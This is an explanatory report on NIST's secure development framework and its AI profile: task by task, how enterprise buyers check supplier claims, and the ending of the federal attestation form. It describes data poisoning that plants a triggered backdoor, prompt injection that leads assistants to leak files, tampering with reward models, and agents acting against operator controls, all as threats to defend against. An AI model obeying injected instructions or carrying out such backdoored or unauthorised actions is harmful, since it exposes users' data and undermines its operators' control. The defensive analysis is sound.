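# NIST-aligned secure development of AI systems and how enterprise customers evaluate it

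## What NIST's secure development guidance is and how it becomes binding

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a research and standards agency within the US Department of Commerce. Its publications include guidance on secure software development, which covers how to build programs with fewer flaws that attackers could exploit and how to deal with the flaws that remain. In July 2024, NIST added a version for artificial intelligence (AI). Companies that buy AI products use this guidance as a shared vocabulary when deciding which suppliers to trust and what to put in their contracts.

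NIST cannot make a private company follow its guidance. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, the agency develops security standards for federal information systems, and the Secretary of Commerce can make some standards mandatory for federal agencies. Everyone else may use the publications "on a voluntary basis", according to a notice at the front. The guidance becomes an obligation for a company only when somebody else adopts it. A legislature can refer to it in a statute, an agency can require it in a rule, or a customer can make it a term of sale. Most enterprise buyers can use only the last of these options.

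The US government has used its own purchasing in the same way. In 2021 President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on national cybersecurity, and NIST revised its software guidance in response, including an appendix that matches clauses of the order to particular practices. The order bound federal agencies and affected software companies only through what those agencies then required of their suppliers. For AI, the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of much of the federal government, wrote its own contract clause on government data in large language models, effective October 19, 2026.

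### The Secure Software Development Framework

*Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1* (Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson, 2022) defines a software development life cycle as a "formal or informal methodology for designing, creating, and maintaining software". Few of these methodologies address security in any detail. A secure development life cycle adds security work to every stage, from the first requirements to the last patch, rather than leaving it until just before release. The main argument for starting early is that fixing a bad design on paper costs less than rebuilding a product that customers already run. The framework also defines vulnerabilities broadly, to include coding bugs, unsafe settings, misplaced trust in another component, and an outdated risk analysis.

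The SSDF, which NIST published as SP 800-218 in 2022, largely collects practices from existing industry and government documents and arranges them in four groups. Each practice has tasks with short codes. For example, PS.2.1 is the first task under the second practice in the PS group.

- Prepare the Organization (PO) covers people, processes and tools. For example, a company writes down the security requirements for its development systems and reviews them at least once a year.
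- Protect the Software (PS) is about tampering and unauthorised access. A company might publish a cryptographic hash of each release, a short fingerprint computed from the file, so that a customer can compute it again and see whether anyone has altered the copy.
- Produce Well-Secured Software (PW) concerns the product itself. One task is to have a qualified person who took no part in the design check it against the security requirements.
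- Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV) begins where the others leave off, with flaws that survive into a release. When a researcher reports one, the company fixes it, then looks for the cause so that it does not ship the same kind of flaw again.

The SSDF (Souppaya et al.) describes outcomes and leaves the methods open. It states that it is not intended as a checklist, that some practices will not apply to some products, and that the thoroughness of each practice will vary with the producer's own assumptions about security. It leaves each organisation to define terms such as "sensitive data", "qualified person" and "well-secured". This flexibility lets a five-person firm and a cloud provider use the same document. But a promise to "follow the SSDF" does not commit a supplier to much, since the supplier can decide which practices are relevant and what many of the important terms mean. A buyer who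 wants an enforceable promise has to specify the tasks, the definitions and the evidence required.

The buyer should name the version as well. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft revision from December 2025, adds two practices. One is planning for continuous improvement of the development process. The other is testing updates and delivering them responsibly, preferably leaving customers in control of what changes on their systems. NIST planned to issue the final text by March 31, 2026, but its project page, *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, still listed version 1.1 as the final one when NIST updated the page on April 13.

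### Why AI strains the scheme

The SSDF fits ordinary programs well because people write the source code, other people can read it, and the data a program processes does not change that code. A payroll system, for example, applies the same tax rule however many salaries it has processed. The AI version of the framework, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya et al., 2024), describes a "blurring of traditional boundaries between system code and system data". A model's behaviour comes from its training data, so anyone who changes that data is in effect changing the program.

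Training produces model weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. A large model has billions of them, too many to review line by line. Booth and colleagues warn that an intruder could tamper with weights, and that hidden code might run unnoticed because some models are too complex to inspect thoroughly. Engineers can track the source code that defines a model's architecture with the usual tools, but the final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose), and developers have trouble recording everything that happened to the data along the way. Booth and colleagues advise developers to apply ordinary secure practices where they fit, go as far as they can elsewhere, and document the gaps that remain. That list of gaps is worth asking a supplier for, because it shows that they have at least looked.

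Because AI models depend on data, they are vulnerable to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in the training data so that the model learns behaviour the attacker wants. Suppose a developer trains a coding assistant on public code. An attacker could publish many files in which a harmless-looking comment always precedes an insecure way of checking passwords. The assistant might then pass every test but write insecure code whenever a programmer types that comment. Reviewing the developer's own source code would not reveal the flaw, because it came from the training data. Booth and colleagues note that developers may acquire datasets from unknown and untrusted sources.

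Language models are also open to attack because they receive instructions in the same form as the material they work on. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, so that the system follows them instead of its user's. An assistant that summarises email might open a message containing the sentence "forward the last ten invoices to this address", and do so. Older software has a related weakness, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equally firm separation. Developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions that arrive inside a document, which helps, but the model may still follow them.

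Repairing an AI model is also different from repairing ordinary software. An engineer who finds an ordinary bug can usually correct a line of code and run a test to show that the correction worked. A developer whose model obeys planted instructions has no such line to correct, but can retrain the model, which may change its behaviour elsewhere, or put filters around it. The company selling the product can also limit what the system may do without a person's approval. It takes measurement to tell whether any of these steps has removed the flaw or only made it rarer, so test results are a much larger part of a buyer's evidence than they would be for a payroll system.

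### The AI development profile

NIST published SP 800-218A (Booth et al.), which this report calls the "AI development profile", to address these problems. In NIST's usage, a profile is a set of SSDF practices and tasks with additions for a particular use. This one covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, and "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that could also be used to cause serious harm. SP 800-218A supplements version 1.1 of the SSDF and states that it should not be used without that document.

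President Biden ordered the profile in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, on safe and trustworthy AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation did not withdraw the profile. NIST describes it as finalised on its project page of April 2026, and lists its status as "Final" in a publication list, with a release date of July 26, 2024. However, the profile still refers to the revoked order for the definition of the models it covers, so a contract that relies on the term "dual-use foundation model" would do better to define it.

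The profile covers only part of what a buyer might worry about. It runs from gathering data through design, training, fine-tuning and evaluation to building the model into other software, but excludes deployment and operation. A vendor could therefore follow every applicable task and still run the finished product carelessly, with weak passwords or nobody watching the logs. The profile also deals only with cybersecurity, so it gives no assurance about privacy or intellectual property. Booth and colleagues do not distinguish between code written by people and code written by AI, because they assume that developers should check all source code for vulnerabilities before using it.

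### NIST's other AI documents

Suppliers often cite several NIST publications together, and some of the names have changed recently. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order on September 29, 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", so federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI", although Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, notes that existing legal definitions stay as they were for now. A buyer will meet four documents besides the SSDF and its AI profile:

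- The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is a voluntary method for managing AI risks of every kind; NIST (2026) published a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, on December 9, 2026, and gHale (2026), in *AI Risk Management Framework Updated*, reports that it keeps the old structure and that comments close on February 8.
- The Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), from July 2024, applies the 2023 framework to generative systems.
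- The attack taxonomy (AI 100-2) gives names and definitions to the ways of attacking machine-learning systems and to the defences; in November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft new edition that concentrates on agents, AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions, with comments due by December 18.
- The Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596), a preliminary draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, adapts NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI, and in November 2026 the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave its status as "Reviewing Comments".

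A supplier who claims to be "aligned with NIST" could mean any of these documents, which serve different purposes. A company can run a conscientious risk committee under the Risk Management Framework without protecting its model weights. A natural response is to ask which document and version the supplier means, and whether it was final or a draft.

### The developer, the vendor and the buyer

An AI product usually involves several organizations. For example, an insurance company may want software that reads contracts and flags unusual terms. The model developer (NIST's term is "AI model producer") trained the language model that reads the contracts. The vendor ("AI system producer") built the contract tool around that model and sells it. The insurer is the buyer ("AI system acquirer"). One company can have two of these roles. The large AI laboratories sell products built on their own models,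 and an insurer that fine-tunes a model on its own claims files also becomes a model developer, with some of that role's duties.

Each party knows things the others do not. Only the developer knows where the training data came from and who had access to the weights. The vendor decides what the tool may do, such as whether it can send email or only display text. The insurer knows which documents its staff will upload and how much damage a leak would cause. Yet the insurer may have a contract only with the vendor, and the vendor may know little more about the model's training than the developer has published.

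When something goes wrong, it can be hard to tell whether the vendor or the developer is responsible. For example, a counterparty might hide an instruction in a draft contract, and the tool might obey it and send a confidential file outside the company. The vendor can argue that a sound model would have ignored the instruction. The developer can reply that the vendor should not have let a tool that reads strangers' documents send files unsupervised. Both have a point, and neither the SSDF nor the AI development profile settles who is responsible for this particular product. Booth and colleagues suggest that the buyer make an agreement with the vendor, the developer or both that assigns every practice and task to one of them and specifies how each company will attest, or formally declare, that it has done its share. If the buyer has no dealings with the developer, the vendor has to obtain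 the developer's commitments and pass them on.

A buyer can rely on an agreement like this only as far as it can check compliance, and the insurer will rarely be able to inspect a training run. It may instead see five kinds of evidence: the companies' own declarations, files and records it can check itself, security test results, findings from outside auditors and government evaluators, and the history of incidents and patches.

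## What NIST asks of AI developers, task by task

The AI development profile is mostly a table of 48 tasks. Six are new, and the other 42 come from SSDF 1.1, a few with changed wording. The table keeps the four SSDF groups (PO, PS, PW and RV), which sort tasks by purpose, so tasks that a developer would do in the same week can be many pages apart.

### How to read an entry

PO.1.2, a task from the planning stage, has one of everything. The task itself is the same as in the SSDF: write down the security requirements that the company's own software has to meet, and keep the list current. Next to it is a priority, in this case high. Then come three items that Booth and colleagues wrote for AI:

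- PO.1.2.R1 is a recommendation, meaning something the developer should do. Company policy should support the current security requirements for AI models, whether these come from laws, contracts or standards.
- PO.1.2.C1 is a consideration, something the developer should think about doing. Here it is extending the rules the company already has for sorting data by sensitivity.
- PO.1.2.N1 is a note, which only gives information. It mentions data, model and system cards as possible forms of documentation.

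"High" means that a task is critically important compared with the others. "Medium" means that it directly supports the security of AI development, and "low" that it helps but generally matters no more than most other tasks. The SSDF does not rank its tasks. Booth and colleagues rate 21 tasks high, 22 medium and five low, but they offer this ranking as a starting point and expect organisations to set their own.

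The priority ranking reflects danger to the model more than usefulness to a customer. NIST gives medium priority to configuring tools to keep records of secure development (PO.3.3), giving customers hashes or signatures (PS.2.1) and sharing data on where components came from (PS.3.2), and low priority to archiving each release (PS.3.1). A buyer who asked only for the high-priority tasks might get a supplier that guards its weights well but can provide little evidence that it does.

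The last column of the table cites related passages in other documents, including OWASP's list of the ten most serious weaknesses in language-model applications. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. The entry for protecting weights, for example, cites item LLM10, model theft. A buyer worried about a particular attack can use the column to find the tasks that address it, but needs version 1.1 of the OWASP list because the table uses that version's codes. For ten tasks, the table has no AI-specific items, and the developer refers to the SSDF instead.

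### Planning for threats

Threat modelling (PW.1.1, high) means working out who might attack a system, what they would want and how they could get it. Booth and colleagues recommend including threats specific to AI and give seven examples: poisoned training data, malicious or unwanted content in inputs and outputs, prompts that overload the system, attacks through suppliers, leaks of information, theft of weights, and badly configured data pipelines. The developer of a model that reads contracts might consider a rival who wants a copy of the weights and a fraudster who wants the model to overlook a particular clause. The developer would then need to restrict access to the weights because of the rival, and to check the training data and test how the model handles hostile documents because of the fraudster.

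NIST's considerations for this task are to revisit the threat model for later versions and to check that no significant security decision depends on the model without a person involved. A bank that relies solely on a language model to decide whether a login is genuine would fail this check.

The seven examples date from 2024, and the entry relies on the 2023 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy. The draft new edition has a separate index for attacks on agents. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) sorts attacks by life cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A developer could use these categories to organize its own threat model. A supplier whose threat model follows only the 2024 examples may have considered stolen weights carefully but given little thought to the risks of an assistant that can make payments.

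The developer then has to check the design against the threats (PW.2.1, high priority). The SSDF allows a review by a qualified person who wasn't involved in the design, an automated check, or both. Booth and colleagues changed "and/or" to "and" in the AI profile, so a developer needs both.

### Separating and watching the workplace

Developers write code, train models, test them and distribute them in different "environments", meaning sets of computers and accounts for one kind of work. PO.5.1 (high) is about keeping these apart and protecting each one, so that an attacker who gets hold of a programmer's laptop does not thereby reach the training cluster. For AI, the recommendations include:

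- keeping sensitive data only in places the organisation has approved;
- giving each person and program no more access to training pipelines than their work needs (the principle of least privilege);
- watching for changes in the model registry, the store where a developer keeps its model versions;
- limiting how much people can use a model while it is still in development;
- searching continuously for passwords and keys that someone has left in readable text.

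PO.5.3 (high), the first of the six new tasks, is to continuously monitor how software behaves in the developer's development environments. The SSDF includes this monitoring only among the optional examples for PO.5.1, so the profile gives it much more weight. The task is meant to catch attackers who already have access, either intruders with a stolen password or dishonest employees. A developer would log which accounts read the weights, what training jobs are running and how much data leaves the network, and would set thresholds for alerts. If an account that normally opens test reports starts copying a file of several hundred gigabytes at three in the morning, someone should be alerted immediately. Booth and colleagues leave the threshold to the developer, so two companies can both claim to meet PO.5.3 even if only one would have noticed the copying.

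Developers now also have to watch the models themselves. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, lists ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that break their operator's controls. The practices include monitoring for unexpected activity, and testing and securing the monitors. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. PO.5.3 covers suspicious activity "and other issues", which is broad enough to include such incidents, but a developer that set up its monitoring in 2024 probably had human intruders in mind.

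### Checking and protecting the data

PS.1.2 (new, high) covers protecting data the developer already holds from attackers who get into its storage and alter files or steal private ones. The task applies to test data as well as training data, since an attacker who removes difficult cases from a test set can make a weak model look strong. NIST recommends continuously monitoring whether any data has changed and whether non-public data has leaked. A developer could hash each file when it arrives and again before every training run. If the two hashes differ, the file has changed. Matching hashes only show that the file is the same one that arrived, so this check can't detect poisoning that happened before the developer downloaded it.

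PW.3.1 (new, high) is to analyse the data itself for signs of poisoning, tampering, bias and homogeneity before using it, and to address any problems found. Booth and colleagues list methods such as anomaly detection, filtering and fact-checking. To catch poisoned files that would teach a coding assistant to write insecure password checks after a certain comment, an engineer could search the training code for phrases that occur much more often beside insecure code than elsewhere. This has a fair chance of working if the attacker uploaded hundreds of near-identical files from new accounts. A patient attacker would vary the files, and a training set can be so large that people read only a small sample of it. Having a person examine the data is a consideration, not a recommendation. The entry gives no sample size or detection rate, so a developer could count either a serious search or a basic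 spam filter as PW.3.1.

Although PW.3.1 mentions bias, Booth and colleagues describe the purpose of PW.3 as keeping out data that would harm the model's cybersecurity, and they list bias among the risks that the profile does not address. A buyer of recruitment software should not take a supplier's work on PW.3.1 as evidence that the product treats applicants fairly.

PW.3.2 (new, medium) is to track the provenance of all this data where it is known, and to record which data has no known origin. The record would list each source, the date of collection and whatever the developer did to the data afterwards. It also helps with poisoning, but mostly after the poisoning has happened. Suppose researchers discover that an attacker controlled a popular code archive for six months. A developer with good records can tell within a day which of its models trained on files from that archive in that period,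 while one without them may have to treat all its models as suspect.

The qualification "when known" is realistic, since nobody can trace every page of a large web crawl, but it also lets a developer complete the task with a list on which most entries are "unknown". A buyer would learn more by asking what share is unknown. The profile doesn't require the developer to answer, because telling outsiders where the training data came from is only a consideration (PS.3.2.C1).

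Under PW.3.3 (new, medium), the developer includes adversarial samples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, in the training and test data. This should make the model harder to attack. To defend against prompt injection, for example, a developer might write several thousand documents containing hidden instructions and train the model to carry on with the user's request. It would then test the model on attacks of a quite different design, held back from training, because a model can learn to recognise the particular tricks in its training data and still fall for new ones. Booth and colleagues also recommend controls on the samples themselves. That seems wise, since a developer that trained on mislabelled attacks would in effect be poisoning its own model.

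### Guarding the weights

The SSDF already has a task for storing code so that only authorised people and tools can reach it (PS.1.1, high). For AI, the developer extends this to models, weights, pipelines and reward models. A reward model is a second model that scores the main model's answers during training, and training pushes the main model towards high-scoring answers. Anyone who could tamper with the scoring could train the main model to behave badly without touching its weights or training data. This is presumably why Booth and colleagues recommend storing reward models separately from model weights and training data.

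NIST also recommends allowing only indirect access to weights, for example through a service that runs the model and returns its answers without releasing the weights file. It lists preventing all human access as a consideration. A supplier that lets five engineers work on the weights through a controlled service has followed the recommendation but not adopted the consideration. That may be reasonable, since someone has to be able to make repairs when the automation fails. A buyer could still ask how many people have access and who approved them.

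PS.1.3 (new, high) covers only model weights and their associated settings, and addresses both theft and tampering. The developer keeps weights apart from training data, limits access, monitors for changes and adds protection in proportion to the risk. The suggested measures include encryption, digital signatures, air-gapped computers (which have no network connection) and multi-party authorisation, where no employee can release or change the weights alone. The recommendation to monitor confidentiality applies only to closed models, because published weights are no longer secret.

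Theft of a model's weights mainly hurts the developer, who loses an expensive asset, though a thief can also use the copy to rehearse attacks on the original. Tampering hurts customers, who go on using a model that someone else has changed. Buyers, who often ask who can see the weights, have at least as much reason to ask who can alter them.

### Starting from somebody else's model

Many vendors never train a model from scratch. Booth and colleagues suggest considering an existing model before making a new one (PW.4.1.C1), following the general advice to reuse software that others have already checked. For vendors that use existing models, PW.4.4 (high) may be the most relevant task in the profile. Before using an acquired model or component, they should verify its integrity, provenance and security, then scan and thoroughly test it. Components include datasets, reward models, configuration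 settings and adaptation layers, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust a model for a narrower job.

In practice this is several different jobs. The vendor can check integrity in seconds by comparing the hash of its download with the one the developer published. It can look up provenance in the developer's documentation, to the extent that there is any. Scanning catches malicious code in the file, which is a real danger because some common formats for saving models can carry programs that run as soon as someone opens the file. (Safer formats exist, and the profile mentions them as a consideration under PW.6.1, at low priority.)

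Bad behaviour that the model has learned is much harder to find. A learned backdoor, such as the coding assistant's response to one particular comment, exists only as a pattern across a huge number of weights, so a malware scanner has nothing to match it against. PW.7.2.R1 recommends scanning all AI models for "malware, vulnerabilities, backdoors, and other security issues", but no single operation can find them all. When a vendor reports that it has scanned a model and found nothing, a customer can usefully ask whether it scanned the file or tested the model's behaviour. A vendor that can reach the model only through the developer's online service cannot scan the file and has to rely on the developer to do so.

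### Handling inputs and outputs

PW.5.1 (high) is the SSDF's general task on secure coding. For AI, the developer should treat all model inputs and outputs as potentially hostile. This means logging, analysing and validating them, cleaning up or dropping whatever causes problems, and encoding text so that it cannot run as a program. For example, a contract tool might display the model's summary on a web page. If an attacker has got the model to include a script in the summary, encoding makes the reader's browser show the script as odd-looking text instead of running it.

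Encoding deals with this problem quite reliably but does nothing against prompt injection. A filter can remove injected instructions that it recognises, but an attacker can always rephrase them. PW.5.1 includes both kinds of measure, so a supplier's statement that it "sanitises all inputs and outputs" could refer to either.

Logging also creates a risk if the vendor records every input, because the logs will then hold every contract that the insurer's staff ever uploaded, making them an attractive target for attackers. The profile leaves privacy to other NIST documents, so a buyer has to ask who may read the logs and when the vendor deletes them.

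### Testing and retesting

Under PW.8.1 (high), the developer decides what kinds of tests to run on the finished model. The options include testing components individually, testing them together, and red-teaming, in which testers attack the system as an adversary would. NIST lists as a consideration automating the tests so that old ones are rerun on each new version. Under PW.8.2 (high), the developer designs and runs the tests, then records the results and every problem found.

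The recommendation with the most practical effect is PW.8.2.R2, to retest a model whenever the developer retrains it or adds new data sources. Suppose a vendor's model reliably refuses to reveal one customer's documents to another, and the vendor then fine-tunes it on ten thousand legal questions to improve its answers. The new data has nothing to do with confidentiality, but fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it may no longer refuse reliably. Test results therefore apply only to the version tested, and a report that omits the version number is hard to use.

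R2 mentions only retraining and data. A vendor can greatly change a product's behaviour without either, by rewriting the instructions the model receives before each conversation, removing a filter, or connecting the assistant to email. Connecting it to email probably helps an attacker more than any fine-tuning run, and a vendor could follow R2 fully without retesting afterwards. RV.1.2 (medium) supports a stricter reading, since Booth and colleagues recommend there that developers scan and test models frequently after release, mainly with automation, and audit them periodically. They let the developer decide how often "frequently" is.

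NIST has since moved further towards continuous checking. In June 2026, it announced a mathematical proof about AI that uses the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern the limits of what a formal system can prove (NIST, 2026). NIST presents the proof as support for a security model in which organisations keep monitoring and updating their AI systems. A buyer who accepts this should put less weight on a single thorough test before purchase and more on what the supplier does every month afterwards.

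### After release

The RV tasks apply once a model is in use. The developer should log and analyse inputs and outputs for signs of trouble, follow public databases of vulnerabilities and incidents, and tell its users how to report problems (RV.1.1, high). "Users" here means the vendors and buyers who use the model, so an insurer using it is entitled to expect a reporting address even if it has no contract with the developer. The developer's vulnerability disclosure policy should also cover AI models (RV.1.3, medium).

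RV.2.2 (high) covers how to respond to a known vulnerability. Booth and colleagues remind developers that rebuilding a model takes time and money, which means the fix may be months away. They recommend deciding in advance when to stop using a model and when to go back to an earlier version. For example, a developer might decide to withdraw a model once anyone shows that it leaks data between customers, and to roll back if a new version does worse than the old one on a fixed set of attacks. It is better to write these rules before an incident, because during one people may want to protect a launch or a large account.

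Rolling back ordinary software usually removes a bug that the new version introduced, but rolling back an AI model may not remove a backdoor. Two versions of a model often share most of their training data, so if that data was poisoned, both may have the same backdoor. The developer can find out only if it still has the data. Booth and colleagues say in a note to RV.3.1 that being able to review the data later helps in finding root causes. However, storing data for future reference is only a consideration in the profile, and the archiving task is one of the five with low priority. A developer can therefore discard its training data to save on storage and still follow the profile, but it may never learn what went wrong.

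Another consideration, which buyers can apply to themselves, is to be ready to stop using a model at any time and carry on by other means. For the insurer, this might mean keeping a list of staff who can still review a contract by hand.

### Can a company "comply"?

Booth and colleagues expect organisations to adapt the profile's items and leave some out, depending on risk, cost and feasibility. Like the SSDF, the profile is "not a checklist to follow". Its 48 tasks cover only cybersecurity, and they exclude deployment and operation.

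The table also gives much more detail on what to do than on how to do it. Most SSDF tasks come with examples of possible methods, and PO.5.1 alone has ten. The AI profile has no such column, though NIST was considering one for a later version, and refers readers to the SSDF's examples instead. That works for the 42 older tasks, but the six new ones are not in the SSDF, so developers have no examples to follow for the least familiar work.

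"We comply with SP 800-218A" is a strange claim, because the document sets no pass mark and names no assessor. A company that considered all 48 tasks, decided that 30 did not suit its risks and did the other 18 has arguably used the profile as intended, and so has a company that did all 48. Both could make the same claim in their sales material. Suppliers tend to prefer "aligned with", which commits them to even less.

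This flexibility is deliberate. A fixed standard strict enough for a laboratory with billions of dollars' worth of weights would overwhelm a small firm that fine-tunes a public model, and a precise list of methods from July 2024 would already be out of date. The profile works as a planning tool, but it becomes a problem when a supplier presents it as an achieved result. When Booth and colleagues write about conformance, they mean conformance with the agreement that divides the tasks between the companies. A claim of alignment can likewise become meaningful if it is specific enough that a buyer could find it false.

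| What the supplier writes | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|
| "Our development is aligned with SP 800-218A." | Hardly anything, since the supplier may omit items |
| "We carry out every high-priority task." | A high-priority task that the supplier cannot describe, though it can still interpret each one loosely |
| "For this model we carry out the 40 tasks listed here. The annex explains why we omit the other eight." | A listed task with no records behind it, or an explanation that does not fit the product |
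| "We repeat the attached security tests before releasing any retrained version." | A retrained version with no test log |

The last claim covers a single recommendation, PW.8.2.R2, and many buyers would find it more useful than the first. The third is probably the best claim a buyer can get about a whole development process. Its list of omissions is the most useful part, because a supplier can only write it after going through the tasks one by one.

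### What the SSDF 1.2 draft changes

NIST drafted SSDF 1.2 in response to President Trump's Executive Order 14306 of June 2025, which called for an update on the secure and reliable development and delivery of software. The draft adds two practices with a total of seven tasks.

The three tasks of PO.6, on continuous improvement, cover better development environments, new techniques for avoiding errors, and handling vulnerabilities. As an example of the third, Booth and colleagues suggest revisiting past decisions not to fix something.

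Under PS.4's four tasks for updates, a producer tests every release thoroughly, rolls it out in stages, includes a reliable way to roll it back, and maintains the systems that deliver it.

Among the smaller changes, PW.1.1 adds an example of sharing threat models with customers under controlled disclosure, and PW.4.4 adds one of checking whether a third-party library has changed owners. The reworded RV.1.2 extends the search for vulnerabilities to default and other common configurations.

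Comments on the draft of SSDF 1.2 closed on January 30, 2026, and the final version does not appear to be out yet. A supplier that claims to follow SSDF 1.2 is following a draft, which is fine as long as the supplier says so.

The draft of version 1.2 leaves AI to the separate profile. PS.1 in the draft still protects only code and does not mention training data or weights, so the six new AI tasks have not moved into the general framework. The profile builds on version 1.1, so if NIST finalises version 1.2 without revising the profile, PO.6 and PS.4 will have no AI priorities or recommendations.

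The absence of PS.4 matters more, because updates are a particular problem with AI products. A vendor that hosts its own model can replace it overnight, and the insurer may notice only when the tool starts to flag different clauses. The draft prefers to give customers control over updates, which here would mean letting the insurer stay on a named version until it has tested the next one. Testing every release (PS.4.1) would also go further than the profile's advice to retest after retraining, since a release can change the tool's instructions or connect it to email without any retraining. The rollback task (PS.4.3) fits the profile's recommendation to decide in advance when to roll back, and adds a warning against unauthorised returns to vulnerable versions. A buyer can ask for these tasks now by describing them in full instead of citing an unfinished document by number.

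The numbering can cause confusion because the AI profile, SP 800-218A, reuses a number that the SSDF had retired. PW.3 originally covered third-party software. NIST later moved its contents elsewhere, and the SSDF 1.2 draft still lists PW.3.1 as "Moved to PO.1.3". In the AI profile, PW.3 covers checks on training data. A contract that requires "PW.3.1 of the SSDF" therefore refers to an empty entry, while one that requires "PW.3.1 of SP 800-218A" obliges the developer to look for poisoned data.

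## What developers declare: attestations, questionnaires and system cards

The easiest way for a buyer to get evidence about a supplier's security is to read the supplier's own account of it. The supplier may sign an attestation that it follows named practices, or fill in a questionnaire from the buyer. A model developer may also publish a system card, which describes a model's tests, limits and safeguards. A supplier that lies in these documents may face legal consequences. But the buyer sees only what the supplier chose to write, and the person who wrote it may not know what the engineers actually do.

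### The US government's attestation form

For just over three years, US government policy called for federal agencies to get an attestation before using most commercial software. The policy grew out of Executive Order 14028, which President Biden issued after alleged Russian hackers penetrated federal agencies in the SolarWinds breach, as CyberScoop recounts in *OMB rescinds 'burdensome' Biden-era secure software memo*. The hackers got in through a tampered update from a trusted software company, so agencies had good reason to ask how their suppliers built their products.

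The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, set the rule in memorandum M-22-18, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022). It applied to products, including cloud services, that a company developed or substantially revised after September 14, 2022. A company that could not attest to a practice had to name it, explain how it was reducing the risk and draw up a plan to fix the problem. The agency could use the software if it accepted the explanation. For critical products, an agency could demand an outside assessment instead of the company's own attestation.

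The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a common form for all this in March 2024. According to CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024), the chief executive had to sign it, or another employee with authority to bind the company. (Earlier drafts allowed only the chief executive or chief operating officer, and CISA relented after an industry coalition objected, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form* describes.) The signer declared that "to the best of my knowledge" the company made consistent use of practices in four areas:

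- It develops and builds software in secure environments. It keeps these separate, requires multi-factor authentication, logs access, encrypts credentials and responds to incidents.
- It makes a "good-faith effort" to secure its own code and the components it gets from others, using automated tools or something comparable.
- It keeps provenance records for both, "to the greatest extent feasible".
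- It checks for vulnerabilities before every release, has a process for dealing with what it finds, and lets outsiders report flaws.

The signature also covered future versions of the product until the company told the agency that its practices had changed. This is a strength because software changes much more often than companies sign forms. The qualifying phrases are a weakness because a company with very patchy provenance records could argue that better ones were not feasible.

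CISA's appendix matches the four areas to 31 of the 42 tasks in the SSDF. The 31 do not include threat modelling (PW.1.1) or the six new tasks in the AI development profile, which NIST published four months after the form. A model developer could therefore sign the form truthfully without having checked its training data for poisoning or given its weights any special protection.

The form has another gap that matters for AI products, because it covers the signing company's own code but not third-party components built into the product. The company must still say that it takes steps to manage the risks of those components. The language model in the insurer's contract tool comes from a separate developer, so it would probably count as a third-party component. The vendor's signature would then apply fully to the upload page and the database, but the insurer would learn very little from it about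 the model.

### The dispute over ending it

On January 23, 2026, OMB withdrew the requirement in memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). OMB director Russell Vought wrote that the old policy "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". He called its processes unproven and burdensome, and argued that they kept agencies from setting requirements suited to their own risks and did not address insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and have a policy for checking both. They may still use CISA's form. Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog, advises suppliers not to treat the change as "a pass on software security".

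Technology trade associations welcomed the decision. Henry Young of the Business Software Alliance told Cybersecurity Dive that agencies had found the form hard to apply consistently and that it drew resources away from managing real risks. Ari Schwartz of the law firm Venable said that some agencies sent extra questions after receiving the form, and that some asked companies to vouch for products long past the end of their supported life, which the companies could not honestly do.

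Defenders of the form doubted that it was much of a burden. Nicholas Leiserson, a cyber policy official under Biden, pointed to the government's estimate that it took three hours and 20 minutes to complete. That estimate covers gathering the information and filling in one form, but not the security work. However, the policy was presumably meant to reach companies that would have to start doing that work because of the form. Steve Lipner, who directs the software industry group SAFECode, did not find the form especially burdensome either. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* (Lipner), he writes that his group's main concern was that the form covered only a subset of the SSDF.

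The better argument for a common form is that it saves duplicated work. Allan Friedman, formerly of CISA, wrote on LinkedIn that it helped agencies without the resources to design their own approach and spared vendors dozens of different sets of requirements. Without it, a vendor may face a separate form from each agency, which had already begun to happen under the old policy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* notes that some agencies were using modified forms, and the General Services Administration had its own version (GSA, 2024). Even the Information Technology Industry Council, which praised the withdrawal, urged the White House to guard against fragmented requirements.

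James Lewis, a former government official, told Cybersecurity Dive that the real burden was vendors' fear of liability for misrepresenting their security. If he is right, the form was partly working as intended, because an executive who is afraid to sign has a reason to ask the engineers first. But nobody in the dispute produced data on whether software from companies that signed had fewer vulnerabilities. It was fair to call the policy "unproven", but the agency-by-agency approach that replaced it is also unproven.

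The government also never built much of a system for checking the forms companies signed. In January 2025 President Biden ordered CISA to develop a way to verify centrally that the forms were complete, but President Trump removed the instruction five months later. Checking for completeness would not have established that the forms were true.

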